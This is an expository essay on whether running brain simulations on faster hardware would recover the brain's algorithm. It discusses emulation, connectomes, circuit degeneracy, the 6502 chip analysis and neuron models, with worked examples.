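# Simulating biological neural networks on future hardware, and whether their structure contains the algorithm

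## The claim that better hardware will bring the brain's algorithm with it

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates the activity of nerve cells from equations describing them. Researchers have written such programs for the nervous systems of worms and flies, for pieces of mouse cortex and, with heavy simplification, for networks nearly as large as the human brain. Since the 1990s, some writers on artificial intelligence have predicted that a machine will sooner or later run the brain's own procedure for thinking, whether or not anyone has understood it. They reason that computers keep getting faster, biologists already have good equations for nerve cells, and maps of whole brains are on their way.

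A neuron is a nerve cell that gathers signals from other cells along its branches. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it sends a short electrical pulse, called a spike, down its output fibre. (Some neurons, including most in small worms, never spike.) The pulse ends at synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on the next, mostly by releasing a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to spike. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with several thousand synapses. Synapses change with use, and most neuroscientists think these changes are how learning works.

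A connectome, or wiring diagram, is a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. It leaves out the physiology: how excitable each cell is, how strongly and quickly each synapse acts, and how chemicals in the surrounding tissue affect both. An algorithm is a procedure, such as long division, that turns inputs into outputs by definite steps. Any machine that can carry out those steps can run it. People who speak of the brain's algorithm assume that seeing, remembering and deciding are such procedures, and that silicon could carry them out as well as cells do.

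### Simulation and emulation

A computer can match a brain's behaviour without working as the brain does. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses two terms from computer science to describe the difference. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes that produce them.

Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition starts with a system whose state x(t) changes at each step under a rule f and an input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and whose output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This is too strict for brains, because even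 three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps the distinction and adds that one must always state the level of biophysical detail at which the causes match. It illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the writer's brain state. An emulation of the writer would recall the memory or report that there was none.

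Better hardware would bring the brain's algorithm with it only if it ran an emulation, because only an emulation goes through the same steps as the brain. Lifelike output is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm has been carried over. Neuroscientists often use "simulation" more loosely, for any computed model, so a "brain-scale simulation" need not behave like a brain.

### Four premises and two claims

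Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Neuron models are good enough. A neuron model is a set of equations that turns a nerve cell's inputs into its electrical output, and the existing ones capture whatever matters for the brain's computing.
2. Researchers can obtain the wiring, for whole brains and at the level of single synapses.
3. Wiring plus neuron models fix what the brain computes, so that nothing else about the tissue makes a difference to the algorithm.
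4. Computing power is the main thing lacking.

If all four hold, better hardware brings us closer to the brain's algorithm. Each faster machine can simulate more of the brain, until one is large enough to simulate all of it.

This claim has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that computing power is what is missing today, and it requires every premise on the list. The weak version is that, given complete data, running the brain would be only a matter of computing power. The weak version could be true even if nobody maps a brain for another century, and it does not depend on premise 3 as worded, since "complete data" may include much more than wiring and neuron models. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that a simulation of every particle in the brain would plausibly be enough. If "complete data" means data on every particle, the weak version is almost trivially true for anyone who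 thinks the brain is a physical system, but it is also useless, because nobody could take the measurements or build the computer. It becomes interesting only when someone specifies a smaller set of data and argues that it is enough.

### Who has said what

The roboticist Hans Moravec contributed most to the hardware half of the argument. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He compared the retina with robot vision programs and predicted from this that cheap computers would match the brain in the 2020s. He planned to use efficient programs that imitate what assemblies of a thousand neurons do together, rather than copy individual neurons. His estimate allowed about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one.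 He expected learning to supply more and more of the programs' content as they grew.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked from similar numbers in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, published the same year (Bostrom, 1998). He estimated the requirement at 10^14 operations per second if programs could treat neurons in groups, and 10^17 if they had to treat each one separately. Using Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every year or two, he predicted that the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008. They would reach the higher one in about 2015 if the doubling took 12 months, or 2024 if it took 18. He also thought it "a good bet" that neurons "could be strongly simplified" and replaced with simple standardized elements.

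But Bostrom did not think better hardware would be enough. He wanted to raise an artificial network like a child, which required neuroscientists to first discover the brain's learning rules (perhaps only two or three of them) and an adequate initial architecture, the structure a newborn's cortex starts with. His "wild guess" was that this would take about fifteen years, until 2012. So he accepted something like premise 1, made no use of an adult connectome, and estimated the progress of neuroscience separately from that of hardware. Hardware reached his lower figure on time. In a 2005 postscript, he recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed it, but added that no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence seemed to have occurred. By 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence before 2033 at less than one half.

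In *The Singularity*, an interview from the early 2000s, the inventor Ray Kurzweil granted that without the brain's methods one would have only "an extremely fast calculator". He tried to close the gap by arguing that brain scanning and models of neurons were improving exponentially too, and that a complete map of the human brain, with mathematical models of every region, would exist within thirty years. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the great transformation at about 2045, a date that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson disputed in *The Singularity Is Far*. Kurzweil's exponential trends make premises 1 and 2 more plausible, but they don't support premise 4, because by his own account brain scanning and models of neurons still had to improve along with computing power.

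Sandberg and Bostrom gave the most careful statement of the idea that nobody need understand an emulated brain. They proposed that emulating a brain requires a database of all the necessary low-level facts about it and the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment. One could do this without ever learning why a piece of cortex is organized as it is. They presented this as a hypothesis, and added that "Brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because somebody has to decide which data are relevant and whether the model is behaving properly. They also noted that the mass market drives progress in computers regardless of what neuroscientists do, whereas few researchers work on scanning large amounts of tissue or reading the properties of cells and synapses off the images, and the incentives to do so are weak. They considered progress in those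 areas the hardest to forecast. Their own account therefore gives reasons to doubt that better hardware will bring the brain's algorithm with it.

Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, was bolder. In 2009 he announced that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years", as Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* reported. Later that year he publicly attacked an IBM researcher, Dharmendra Modha, for announcing a simulation of a cat's brain. Their scientific disagreement concerned premise 1, because Modha's model neurons were much cruder than Markram's. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, identifies different problems with Markram's project. Nobody had a connectome of the cortex, so his team assumed that neurons connect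 at random where their fibres happen to touch, and the project had no clear criterion for telling whether it was getting closer to a brain. In 2025, six years after Markram's ten years ended, Zanichelli and colleagues still placed comprehensive emulation of mouse and human brains at the proof-of-concept stage.

### The objection from Allen and Greaves

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil that faster machines are not enough, because the software would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and understanding does not follow Moore's law. Discoveries about the brain come irregularly. The further scientists get, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, an effect Allen and Greaves named the "complexity brake".

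They also rejected the shortcut of copying a brain from a scan. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, they argued, would not let anyone simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together. They wrote that neuroscientists had tried hundreds of times to chain simulated neurons together, and had always found that they needed to know what role the neurons play, how their connections change and how groups of them turn raw stimuli into information.

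AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, an outline and critique of Allen and Greaves's article, fairly objects that a qualitative impression of slow scientific progress cannot show whether science will miss a particular date. The failed simulations are more interesting, but they fit two explanations. The modellers may have lacked a theory of what the neurons were for, as Allen and Greaves assumed, or they may have lacked measurements. A model with the right connections and the wrong synaptic strengths will also fail, and the remedy for that is better data.

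The economist Robin Hanson, who expects brain emulation to work eventually, replied in Overcoming Bias' *Allen & Greaves On Ems* that a sufficiently detailed copy of a bird's body would fly. In his view, modellers need understanding to decide which details to leave out, but they don't need it if they can keep every detail, just as people can play a recording of a song without knowing anything about music. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, drew the same conclusion from scanning technology, which he thinks lets people simulate systems they do not understand.

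Hanson's reply works for the weak claim, but the recording is a poor analogy for anything stronger. A recording stores the output, a sound wave, and plays it back the same way every time. A scan of a dead brain stores its structure at one instant. To get any activity out of it, including a response to something new, the modeller has to supply the rules by which the parts change. Sandberg and Bostrom listed those rules alongside the database, and no scanner produces them automatically.

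Kurzweil declined the defence. Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* reprints a passage in which he answered that he was not proposing to simulate a whole brain "bottom up" without understanding how it processes information. He and Allen agreed that understanding was necessary but disagreed about how fast it would come.

### What would count as evidence

Biologists often attack premise 1 by listing what the models omit. Bray (2011), a Cambridge biologist, found it fatuous to represent a synapse, which contains many hundred kinds of protein, with a single line of code. Modellers don't deny the omissions, which would damage the premise only if they changed what the network does. To test this, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed emulating a small piece of nervous system at several levels of detail and comparing each version with the living tissue. If a coarse version performs the same computation,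 the premise holds at that level for that piece. If every simplification down to the molecular level spoils the result, whole brain emulation is not feasible. Most experts at their 2007 workshop guessed that the right level lay in the wide range between plain networks of spiking cells and models that track the concentrations of chemicals inside each part of a cell.

Premise 2 can be judged on documented results. Complete, carefully checked connectomes of larger and larger brains, produced at a falling cost per neuron, support it. It would be weakened if, beyond some brain size, nobody could store the images or afford to correct the errors in them.

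To test premise 3, researchers can build a model from a measured connectome and standard neuron models, adjust as little else as possible, and compare the activity it predicts with recordings from the animal, including recordings made while experimenters switch particular cells on or off. They also need to run the same model with shuffled wiring as a control, because any success the two versions share does not come from the measured connections. A nervous system that does different things with the same wiring would be evidence against the premise. So would a critical role for chemicals that drift between unconnected cells. Seung, who believed that a connectome plus a model for each type of neuron would be enough to simulate a brain, acknowledged that one might have to give up that belief if these chemicals turned out to be critical.

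Premise 4 is easiest to test on small animals, because computers have long been fast enough to simulate them. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. If computing power were the main obstacle, a faithful emulation of the worm should have appeared many years ago, and if none has, something else was missing. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that nobody had detailed measurements of the electrical behaviour of its cells. For larger brains, one can test whether a model improves when given only more hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues judge today's models to be "severely data-constrained". They also find that the hardware bottlenecks for simulating a mammal's brain are memory and interconnect, the links that carry data between chips, and no longer raw processing speed, which Bostrom singled out in 1998 as the critical number.

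## What it means for a network's structure to contain an algorithm

Premise 3 holds that wiring plus neuron models determine what a brain computes. Whether this is true depends on what "neuron models" includes, so we should list everything a program needs to run a network.

### Wiring, parameters, state and update rule

A connectome records the wiring. The parameters are numbers that stay roughly constant while the network runs, such as how easily each cell fires, how fast it reacts and how strong each synapse is. The current state is everything that changes from moment to moment, above all each cell's voltage. The update rule is the equation that turns the state at one instant into the state at the next.

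Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, write a network in a form that keeps these apart:

x_i' = f(x_i, θ_i) + Σ_j h(x_j, x_i)

Here x_i is the state of neuron i, x_i' is its rate of change, and θ_i denotes the neuron's own parameters. The sum runs over the neurons j that connect to neuron i, which the wiring determines. The functions f and h make up the update rule, and h contains the synaptic strengths, which are also parameters. A computer needs all of these, and a starting value for every x, before it can compute the first step.

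Of these, a connectome supplies only the wiring. According to *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026), it also leaves out the speed of plasticity, which is how quickly synapses or excitability change with activity.

More detailed scans would help, though perhaps not enough. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) discusses how one might predict neurons' activity from the molecules in preserved tissue, and describes the limits of doing so. The number of receptors at a synapse is not the same as the synapse's strength. Some of the relevant chemistry, such as the phosphate tags that alter how a protein works, may be missed by current antibodies or disappear after death. Excitability also depends on the cell's recent activity, which a still image may not show.

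Whether a quantity counts as a parameter or as part of the state depends on how long the simulation runs. Over one second, a synapse's strength is close to constant, so it can be treated as a parameter. Over a year, learning changes it, so it becomes part of the state, and the update rule has to include how it changes. A copy that is supposed to learn therefore has to include more than one that only has to run for a second.

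This makes premise 3 ambiguous. If "neuron models" means the standard equations with typical numbers for each type of cell, the premise is a substantive claim that the particular numbers in a particular brain hardly affect what it computes. If it means the same equations with the correct numbers for every cell and synapse, premise 3 is close to a truism, because only the starting state is missing. But premise 1 then becomes very hard to defend, because nobody has those numbers for a whole brain. The argument equivocates if it uses the first meaning to show that good neuron models already exist and the second to show that they are enough.

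### Running an algorithm that nobody can state

In 1982 the vision scientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system. The computational level describes what problem the system solves. The algorithmic level describes the steps it uses to solve the problem and the internal representations those steps work on. The implementation level describes which physical parts carry out the steps.

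Addition, for example, is the problem of finding the sum of two numbers. Column addition, carrying a one whenever a column passes nine, is one algorithm for it. Counting upwards on one's fingers is another, which gives the same answers by different steps. Pencil marks, gears or transistors can implement column addition. "The brain's algorithm" belongs to the algorithmic level, which describes the steps used to solve a problem.

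How a system is implemented determines which algorithm it runs. In an adding circuit, the transistors, their connections and the way each one switches determine whether the circuit carries ones. Someone who reproduces all of these also reproduces the algorithm, even if they have never heard of carrying. Similarly, when someone copies a machine-code program to a second computer of the same make, that computer runs the same steps even though the person could not write them down.

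A structure can thus contain an algorithm in the sense that it determines it, even if nobody can read the algorithm off the structure. The hardware argument requires only that the structure determine the algorithm, since its goal is a working copy. A neuroscientist may reasonably want more. Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* that models of the brain must support understanding as well as prediction, by exposing their assumptions and causes in a form that people can reason about. A copy that keeps every detail meets that standard poorly.

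Some philosophers have objected that it means nothing to say that a physical object runs an algorithm. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a list of states and a table of which state follows which. John Searle added in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor. Oron Shagrir recounts both arguments, which depend on how we label an object's physical states. Suppose an automaton goes from state A to state B and back to A. A rock warms and cools a little all the time, so its physical condition differs from one second to the next. If we label its condition in the first and third seconds "A" and its condition in between "B", the rock has gone through the automaton's steps. If that were enough to run an algorithm, every brain's wiring would contain every algorithm, as would any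 other physical object.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that implementing an automaton takes more than a single history of states that can be relabelled as the automaton's. The object must also be one that would have made the right transition from states it never entered. The states of a brain-like automaton also have many components, each of which must correspond to its own part of the object, and the rock meets neither requirement.

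Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejected the appeal to transitions that never take place, and Shagrir has argued that a single system can implement several complex automata at once. These worries mostly concern whether computation can explain minds. Whatever one thinks about that, Chalmers's requirement seems right for judging whether a copied network does what the original does, because a copy is meant to respond correctly to inputs the original never received. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation already includes this requirement, since the copy must follow the same rule for every state, not just go through the same sequence of states on one occasion.

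### A chip that researchers could copy but not explain

A computer chip is the favourable case for copying from structure. The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's early game console. A team called Visual6502 photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and traced the circuit, partly by software and partly by hand, to produce a complete connectome of 3,510 transistors. The photographs missed one layer of the chip, so the team also inferred 1,018 simpler transistors from the rest of the circuit.

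Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a simulation built from this wiring that calculated the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. It started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall and drew more than 250 frames of each. Nobody played the games. The simulator ran at 1,000 clock cycles per second, compared with about a million on the real chip, and nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware.

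Jonas and Kording then applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip. They disabled each transistor in turn, as a biologist might destroy a neuron, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,560 were necessary for all three games and 186 for just one. Those 186 perform simple operations, such as steps of an addition, that one game happened to need during its start-up and the others did not, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a Donkey Kong transistor.

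The remaining methods did no better. Some transistors switched more often at particular levels of screen brightness, much as cells in the visual system respond to particular stimuli, but the ones Jonas and Kording singled out had no direct connection with brightness. An algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one. Activity averaged over patches of the chip had brain-like rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation. Compressing the activity of all the transistors into six signals did pick up the chip's clock and its read-write line. But none of these results showed what an electrical engineering student learns, which is that the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers through an arithmetic unit.

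Jonas and Kording's results leave open the possibility that other methods might find the algorithm in the wiring. They note that games exercise many functions at once, and that tests isolating one operation would have told them more. They also say that a theory would have helped, because someone who knows that processors have adders can look for one. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* took up their challenge for a fruit-fly circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks which way the fly is facing. The paper simplified the circuit's layout and then searched for synaptic strengths that would make the circuit work as a ring attractor, a ring of cells in which a moving bump of activity marks the heading. This search used an idea of what the circuit does to fill in the missing strengths, whereas the hardware argument needs the structure to supply everything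 without such an idea.

The copy worked when the analysis did not mainly because the chip had few kinds of parts, and those parts were completely known. A transistor has three terminals, and engineers know exactly how its output depends on its inputs. In a digital chip it acts as a switch, so small differences between transistors do not affect the result, and a connection is either there or not there. The update rule and the parameters came from textbooks, which left only the wiring to discover. Human neurons, by contrast, come in hundreds of types, behave somewhat randomly, and have many different proteins at every synapse. Jonas and Kording point out that no technique can yet recover the input-output behaviour of each neuron along with its connections.

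The chip's 3,510 transistors ran three different games with the same wiring. That wiring contained the procedure for executing instructions, but the procedure for Donkey Kong was in the game's memory, which Jonas and Kording supplied as separate files. Nobody could have recovered the game's procedure from photographs of the processor. If some of what a person has learned is stored in the strengths of synapses rather than in their layout, a bare wiring diagram of the brain would leave that out too.

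### Two neurons with one diagram and two computations

Two model neurons are enough to produce the unfavourable case. Let x and y be their firing rates. Neuron X receives a constant input of 1.1 and neuron Y a constant input of 1.0, and each inhibits the other with strength w:

x' = −x + max(0, 1.1 − w·y)

y' = −y + max(0, 1.0 − w·x)

Each rate moves towards whatever remains of the neuron's input after inhibition, and it cannot fall below zero.

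With w = 0.5, the rates stop changing when x = 1.1 − 0.5y and y = 1.0 − 0.5x, which gives x = 0.8 and y = 0.6. Both neurons stay active, and their rates differ by 0.2, twice the difference between their inputs. In general, as long as both stay active, the circuit multiplies the input difference by 1/(1 − w). The circuit makes a graded comparison, since its output gives both which input is larger and by how much.

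With w = 2, the circuit instead chooses between the inputs. Starting from rest, both rates climb, with X slightly ahead. While both neurons are still receiving net input, the gap d = x − y obeys d' = d + 0.1, so it grows exponentially. Once x passes 0.5, the inhibition on Y exceeds Y's input, and y decays to zero. Without inhibition from Y, x rises to 1.1. The circuit settles at 1.1 and 0, and its output no longer reflects the size of the weaker input.

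| Strength w | Starting rates (x, y) | Final rates (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1.1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 1.0 |

The last row shows why the state matters. When w = 2, a head start lets Y shut X off even though X has the larger input, and X's input would then have to exceed 2.0 to reverse the result. This circuit therefore has a memory. When w = 0.5, the effect of the starting state fades, so a copy made without the original voltages would differ from the original only temporarily.

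The circuit's behaviour also depends on the update rule. Without the floor at zero, rates can go negative. The circuit with w = 0.5 still ends at 0.8 and 0.6, but with w = 2 the two rates diverge, one towards plus infinity and the other towards minus infinity.

Suppose a microscope finds twenty synapses from X to Y and twenty from Y to X. If each synapse contributes 0.025, the total in each direction is 0.5 and the circuit compares. If each contributes 0.1, the total is 2 and the circuit chooses. The connectome, including the synapse counts, is identical in both cases. Without knowing the strength per synapse, neither better neuron equations nor a faster computer would let us determine which of the two the circuit does.

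Real neurons in this arrangement have an even wider range of behaviour. In the leech, pairs of neurons that inhibit each other help to time the heartbeat. In *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012) varied eight parameters of an established model of such a pair. They simulated every combination, which gave more than ten million versions of the two-cell circuit, all with the same wiring diagram. They sorted the results into ten classes of activity, including silence, steady spiking and asymmetric firing by the two cells.

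### Degeneracy in the lobster's stomach

The best-studied example of the problem is a small group of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three sets of cells fire in bursts in a fixed order. Biologists know its connections well, and its output is easy to measure.

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to overwhelm the receiving cell. They made five or six versions of each neuron, with different mixtures of ion channels, the pores that let current through the membrane. They then simulated all 20,250,000 possible combinations.

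About 20 per cent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, requiring 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, to fall within the ranges they had measured in 99 lobsters. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent. These circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 possible combinations of neurons, and every synapse but one ranged over the full set of strengths. That one almost always had to be weak, as it is in the animal.

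Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when different sets of parameters produce the same behaviour. Prinz and colleagues also found that circuits with identical synaptic strengths produced very different rhythms when their neurons had different ion channels, and some produced no regular rhythm. So even a connectome that included the exact strength of every synapse would not determine this circuit's output.

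*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (Fournier, Alonso and Marder, 2025) suggests that the missing numbers may matter most. Fournier and colleagues built a hundred models of the same circuit, all with realistic rhythms but widely different parameters, then changed each model's parameters by random amounts. In every model, changes to the neurons' own channels disrupted the rhythm more readily than changes to the synapses. Each model has 27 channel strengths but only seven synaptic ones, which may explain part of the difference. The circuit also has a built-in pacemaker cell, so it may depend more on its cells' properties than a piece of cortex does.

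These results all come from modelling, which can only show what would work. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether databases of simulated circuits are a suitable way to find out if real animals are built so differently from one another. Prinz and colleagues did have some evidence from living tissue, as measurements of the same identified neuron in different animals had found severalfold differences in channel density. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports the same effect in pyloric circuits built from much simpler model neurons. Their bursts came in the same order with similar timing, although seven of the 15 parameters ranged over more than 94 per cent of the values allowed.

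Even with degeneracy, someone who guesses the settings when copying a brain is likely to be wrong. Half a million settings produce a proper rhythm, but 97.8 per cent of all those tried failed the stricter test. Circuits that match under one condition can also behave differently under another. In the two-neuron circuit, X settles at 0.8 whether w is 0.5 or 0.75, but Y settles at 0.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Anyone who watched only X would call the two circuits equivalent. If a drug or hormone raised w by 0.25 in each, both neurons would stay active in the first circuit, but Y would fall silent in the second. A model that matches the lobster's normal rhythm is therefore a simulation in the strict sense, and may or may not be an emulation.

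Animals can change how a circuit behaves without changing its wiring. A horse, for example, switches from a trot to a gallop much faster than its nerves could rewire themselves. Fyon and colleagues simulated a circuit of four motor neurons, one per leg, controlled by four other neurons, two for each gait. A controller representing the brain's neuromodulators adjusts the ion channels of the control neurons so that one pair fires in bursts and the other fires steadily. The bursting pair sets the gait. The switch from gallop to trot worked in 200 versions of the network whose channel strengths differed by up to a factor of five, with no change to any connection. The wiring still mattered, because an alternative layout with a single control neuron for each gait produced no stable gait. In this model, the parameters select one of the gaits that the wiring makes available.

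### How much a few recordings can add

In theory, one wiring diagram can leave open an arbitrarily large range of behaviours. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, studied artificial networks whose connection strengths are all random and frozen. Only the biases can be adjusted, each a constant input to one unit and roughly comparable to a neuron's excitability. The researchers proved that if such a network is wide enough, some choice of biases will almost certainly make it approximate any given continuous function, to any accuracy, over a bounded range of inputs. They proved a similar result for recurrent networks, in which units feed back on one another. These can approximate, over any finite time, the behaviour of a broad class of systems that change by a continuous rule.

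In the proof, some group among enough random units will happen to have nearly the right connections for the task, and strongly negative biases can silence the rest. The proof requires enormously wide networks, but far smaller ones did well in practice. Williams and colleagues trained one set of 32,000 units on seven image-recognition tasks, changing only the biases from task to task. On most tasks it did about as well as a network of the same size with all 25 million parameters trained.

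Random connections are the worst case, as Williams and colleagues say. Evolution and learning have shaped a brain's wiring, so it may restrict the brain's possible functions far more than random connections do. Still, the theorem rules out any general principle that connections determine computation. If they do in brains, it is because of some particular feature of brains, which researchers still have to identify.

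A more practical question is what one would have to measure besides the wiring. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) examined this in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, using pairs of simulated networks. One network, the "teacher", represents the brain. The other, the "student", has the teacher's exact connections but not the parameters of its individual neurons, such as biases and gains (how steeply a neuron's output rises with its input). The researchers adjusted the student's parameters until it reproduced the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the others.

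The connectome alone often does not determine a network's activity. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* summarizes the theory that a fixed wiring diagram allows many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that with such recordings, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance. The same procedure failed without the connectome.

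The connectome probably helps so much because it leaves far fewer unknowns. A network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million connection strengths. If the connections are known and each neuron has only an unknown bias and gain, 2,000 unknowns remain, and each affects the rest of the network through known routes. The two-neuron circuit is a small example. x reaches the same final value whether w = 0.5 or w = 0.75, but it gets there at different rates. Two time units after a start from rest, x is about 0.73 in one case and 0.66 in the other. A recording of X over time therefore identifies both w and the unrecorded activity of Y.

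The number of neurons one has to record depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that make up the activity. If 10,000 neurons only produce mixtures of ten patterns, their activity has ten dimensions, and adding 90,000 neurons that follow the same patterns does not increase the number of neurons one has to record. One can also use the theory to estimate which neurons would be most informative to record next.

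This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to turn a connectome into a working model, but it has conditions. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested the theory on two networks with wiring from real flies, but the activity came from simulated teachers, so the student started with the correct form of update rule. For a living brain, choosing the equations is a separate problem. A small circuit with one job may well have few dimensions, but a whole brain engaged in everything an animal does presumably has many more, so it would need more recordings. The recordings also have to come from the brain while it is alive and working, or from a sufficiently similar living brain. Someone who has only a preserved brain and a perfect map of it cannot make them.

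## How much detail a neuron model needs

Neuron models range from a single equation to descriptions with thousands of variables, and the most detailed ones that modellers run need over a hundred thousand times as much computation as the simplest. Whether premise 1 is plausible, and how much computation it requires, depends on which of these models is good enough.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a model needs to include the cell's shape. A pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of the cortex, receives most of its input on long branches called dendrites, which lead to the cell body, or soma. A point neuron model ignores the branches and treats the whole cell as one electrical unit. A multi-compartment model divides the cell into connected pieces, each with its own voltage.

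### From one equation to thousands

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is the simplest point neuron in common use. It treats the membrane as a store of charge with a leak:

C·V' = I − (V − E)/R

V is the voltage across the membrane, I the incoming current, C the membrane's capacity to hold charge, R its resistance and E its resting voltage. When V reaches a fixed threshold, the program records a spike and sets V back to a reset value.

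Suppose R is 100 megohms and C is 200 picofarads, and the cell rests at −70 millivolts and spikes at −50. The product of R and C, 20 milliseconds, is the cell's time constant. A steady current of 0.3 nanoamperes would eventually raise the voltage by R·I, or 30 millivolts, to −40. If the computer works in steps of one millisecond, each step covers a twentieth of the remaining distance to −40. The voltage goes from −70 to −68.5, then to −67.1, and after 21 steps it is −50.2. The 22nd step takes it to −49.7, past the threshold, so the cell spikes and the voltage returns to −70. This happens about 45 times a second. With half the current, the voltage would level off at −55 and the cell would never spike.

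In *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, Izhikevich (2004) counted four arithmetic operations and one comparison for each step of the leaky integrate-and-fire model. He nevertheless called it "one of the worst models to use in simulations". It reproduces only a few of the 20 responses to simple currents that he listed for real neurons. It cannot fire in bursts, slow its firing under a steady input, or delay its spike when the input is weak.

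Izhikevich's own model adds a second variable, u, which builds up with activity and pulls the voltage back down:

v' = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

u' = a(bv − u)

When v reaches 30 millivolts, the model resets v to c and increases u by d. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.2, setting c = −65 and d = 8 produces a cell that spikes regularly but gradually fires more slowly, while c = −50 and d = 2 produces repeated bursts. With suitable values for the four parameters, the model can reproduce all 20 behaviours using 13 operations per simulated millisecond, but none of the parameters corresponds directly to anything in a real neuron.

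The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived in 1952 from measurements on a squid's giant nerve fibre, describes the ion channels themselves:

C·V' = I − g_Na·m³h·(V − E_Na) − g_K·n⁴·(V − E_K) − g_L·(V − E_L)

The last three terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each g is the maximum conductance of the channels of one kind, and each E is the voltage at which their current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each follows an equation of the form m' = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m, where α and β are the opening and closing rates at the present voltage. A spike now follows from the equations, because a rising voltage opens sodium channels, which raise it further until they close and potassium channels open. Izhikevich estimated that simulating one millisecond of the model takes 1,200 operations.

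His ranking depends partly on the size of the time step. He used steps of one millisecond for his own model and a tenth of a millisecond for Hodgkin–Huxley. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long worked out how small the steps must be for accurate solutions. They concluded that the two models need about the same amount of computation, and that only integrate-and-fire needs clearly less.

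A multi-compartment model applies equations of the Hodgkin–Huxley kind to each piece of the cell and lets current flow between neighbours:

C_k·V_k' = (channel and synaptic currents in piece k) + Σ_j g_kj·(V_j − V_k)

Such a model can reproduce spikes that start in a dendrite and may never reach the soma. A widely used model of a rat's pyramidal cell has 639 dendritic segments and about a dozen kinds of ion channel. At 1,200 operations per segment per millisecond, it would need nearly 800,000 operations per millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues report a view that two to five compartments are enough in many situations.

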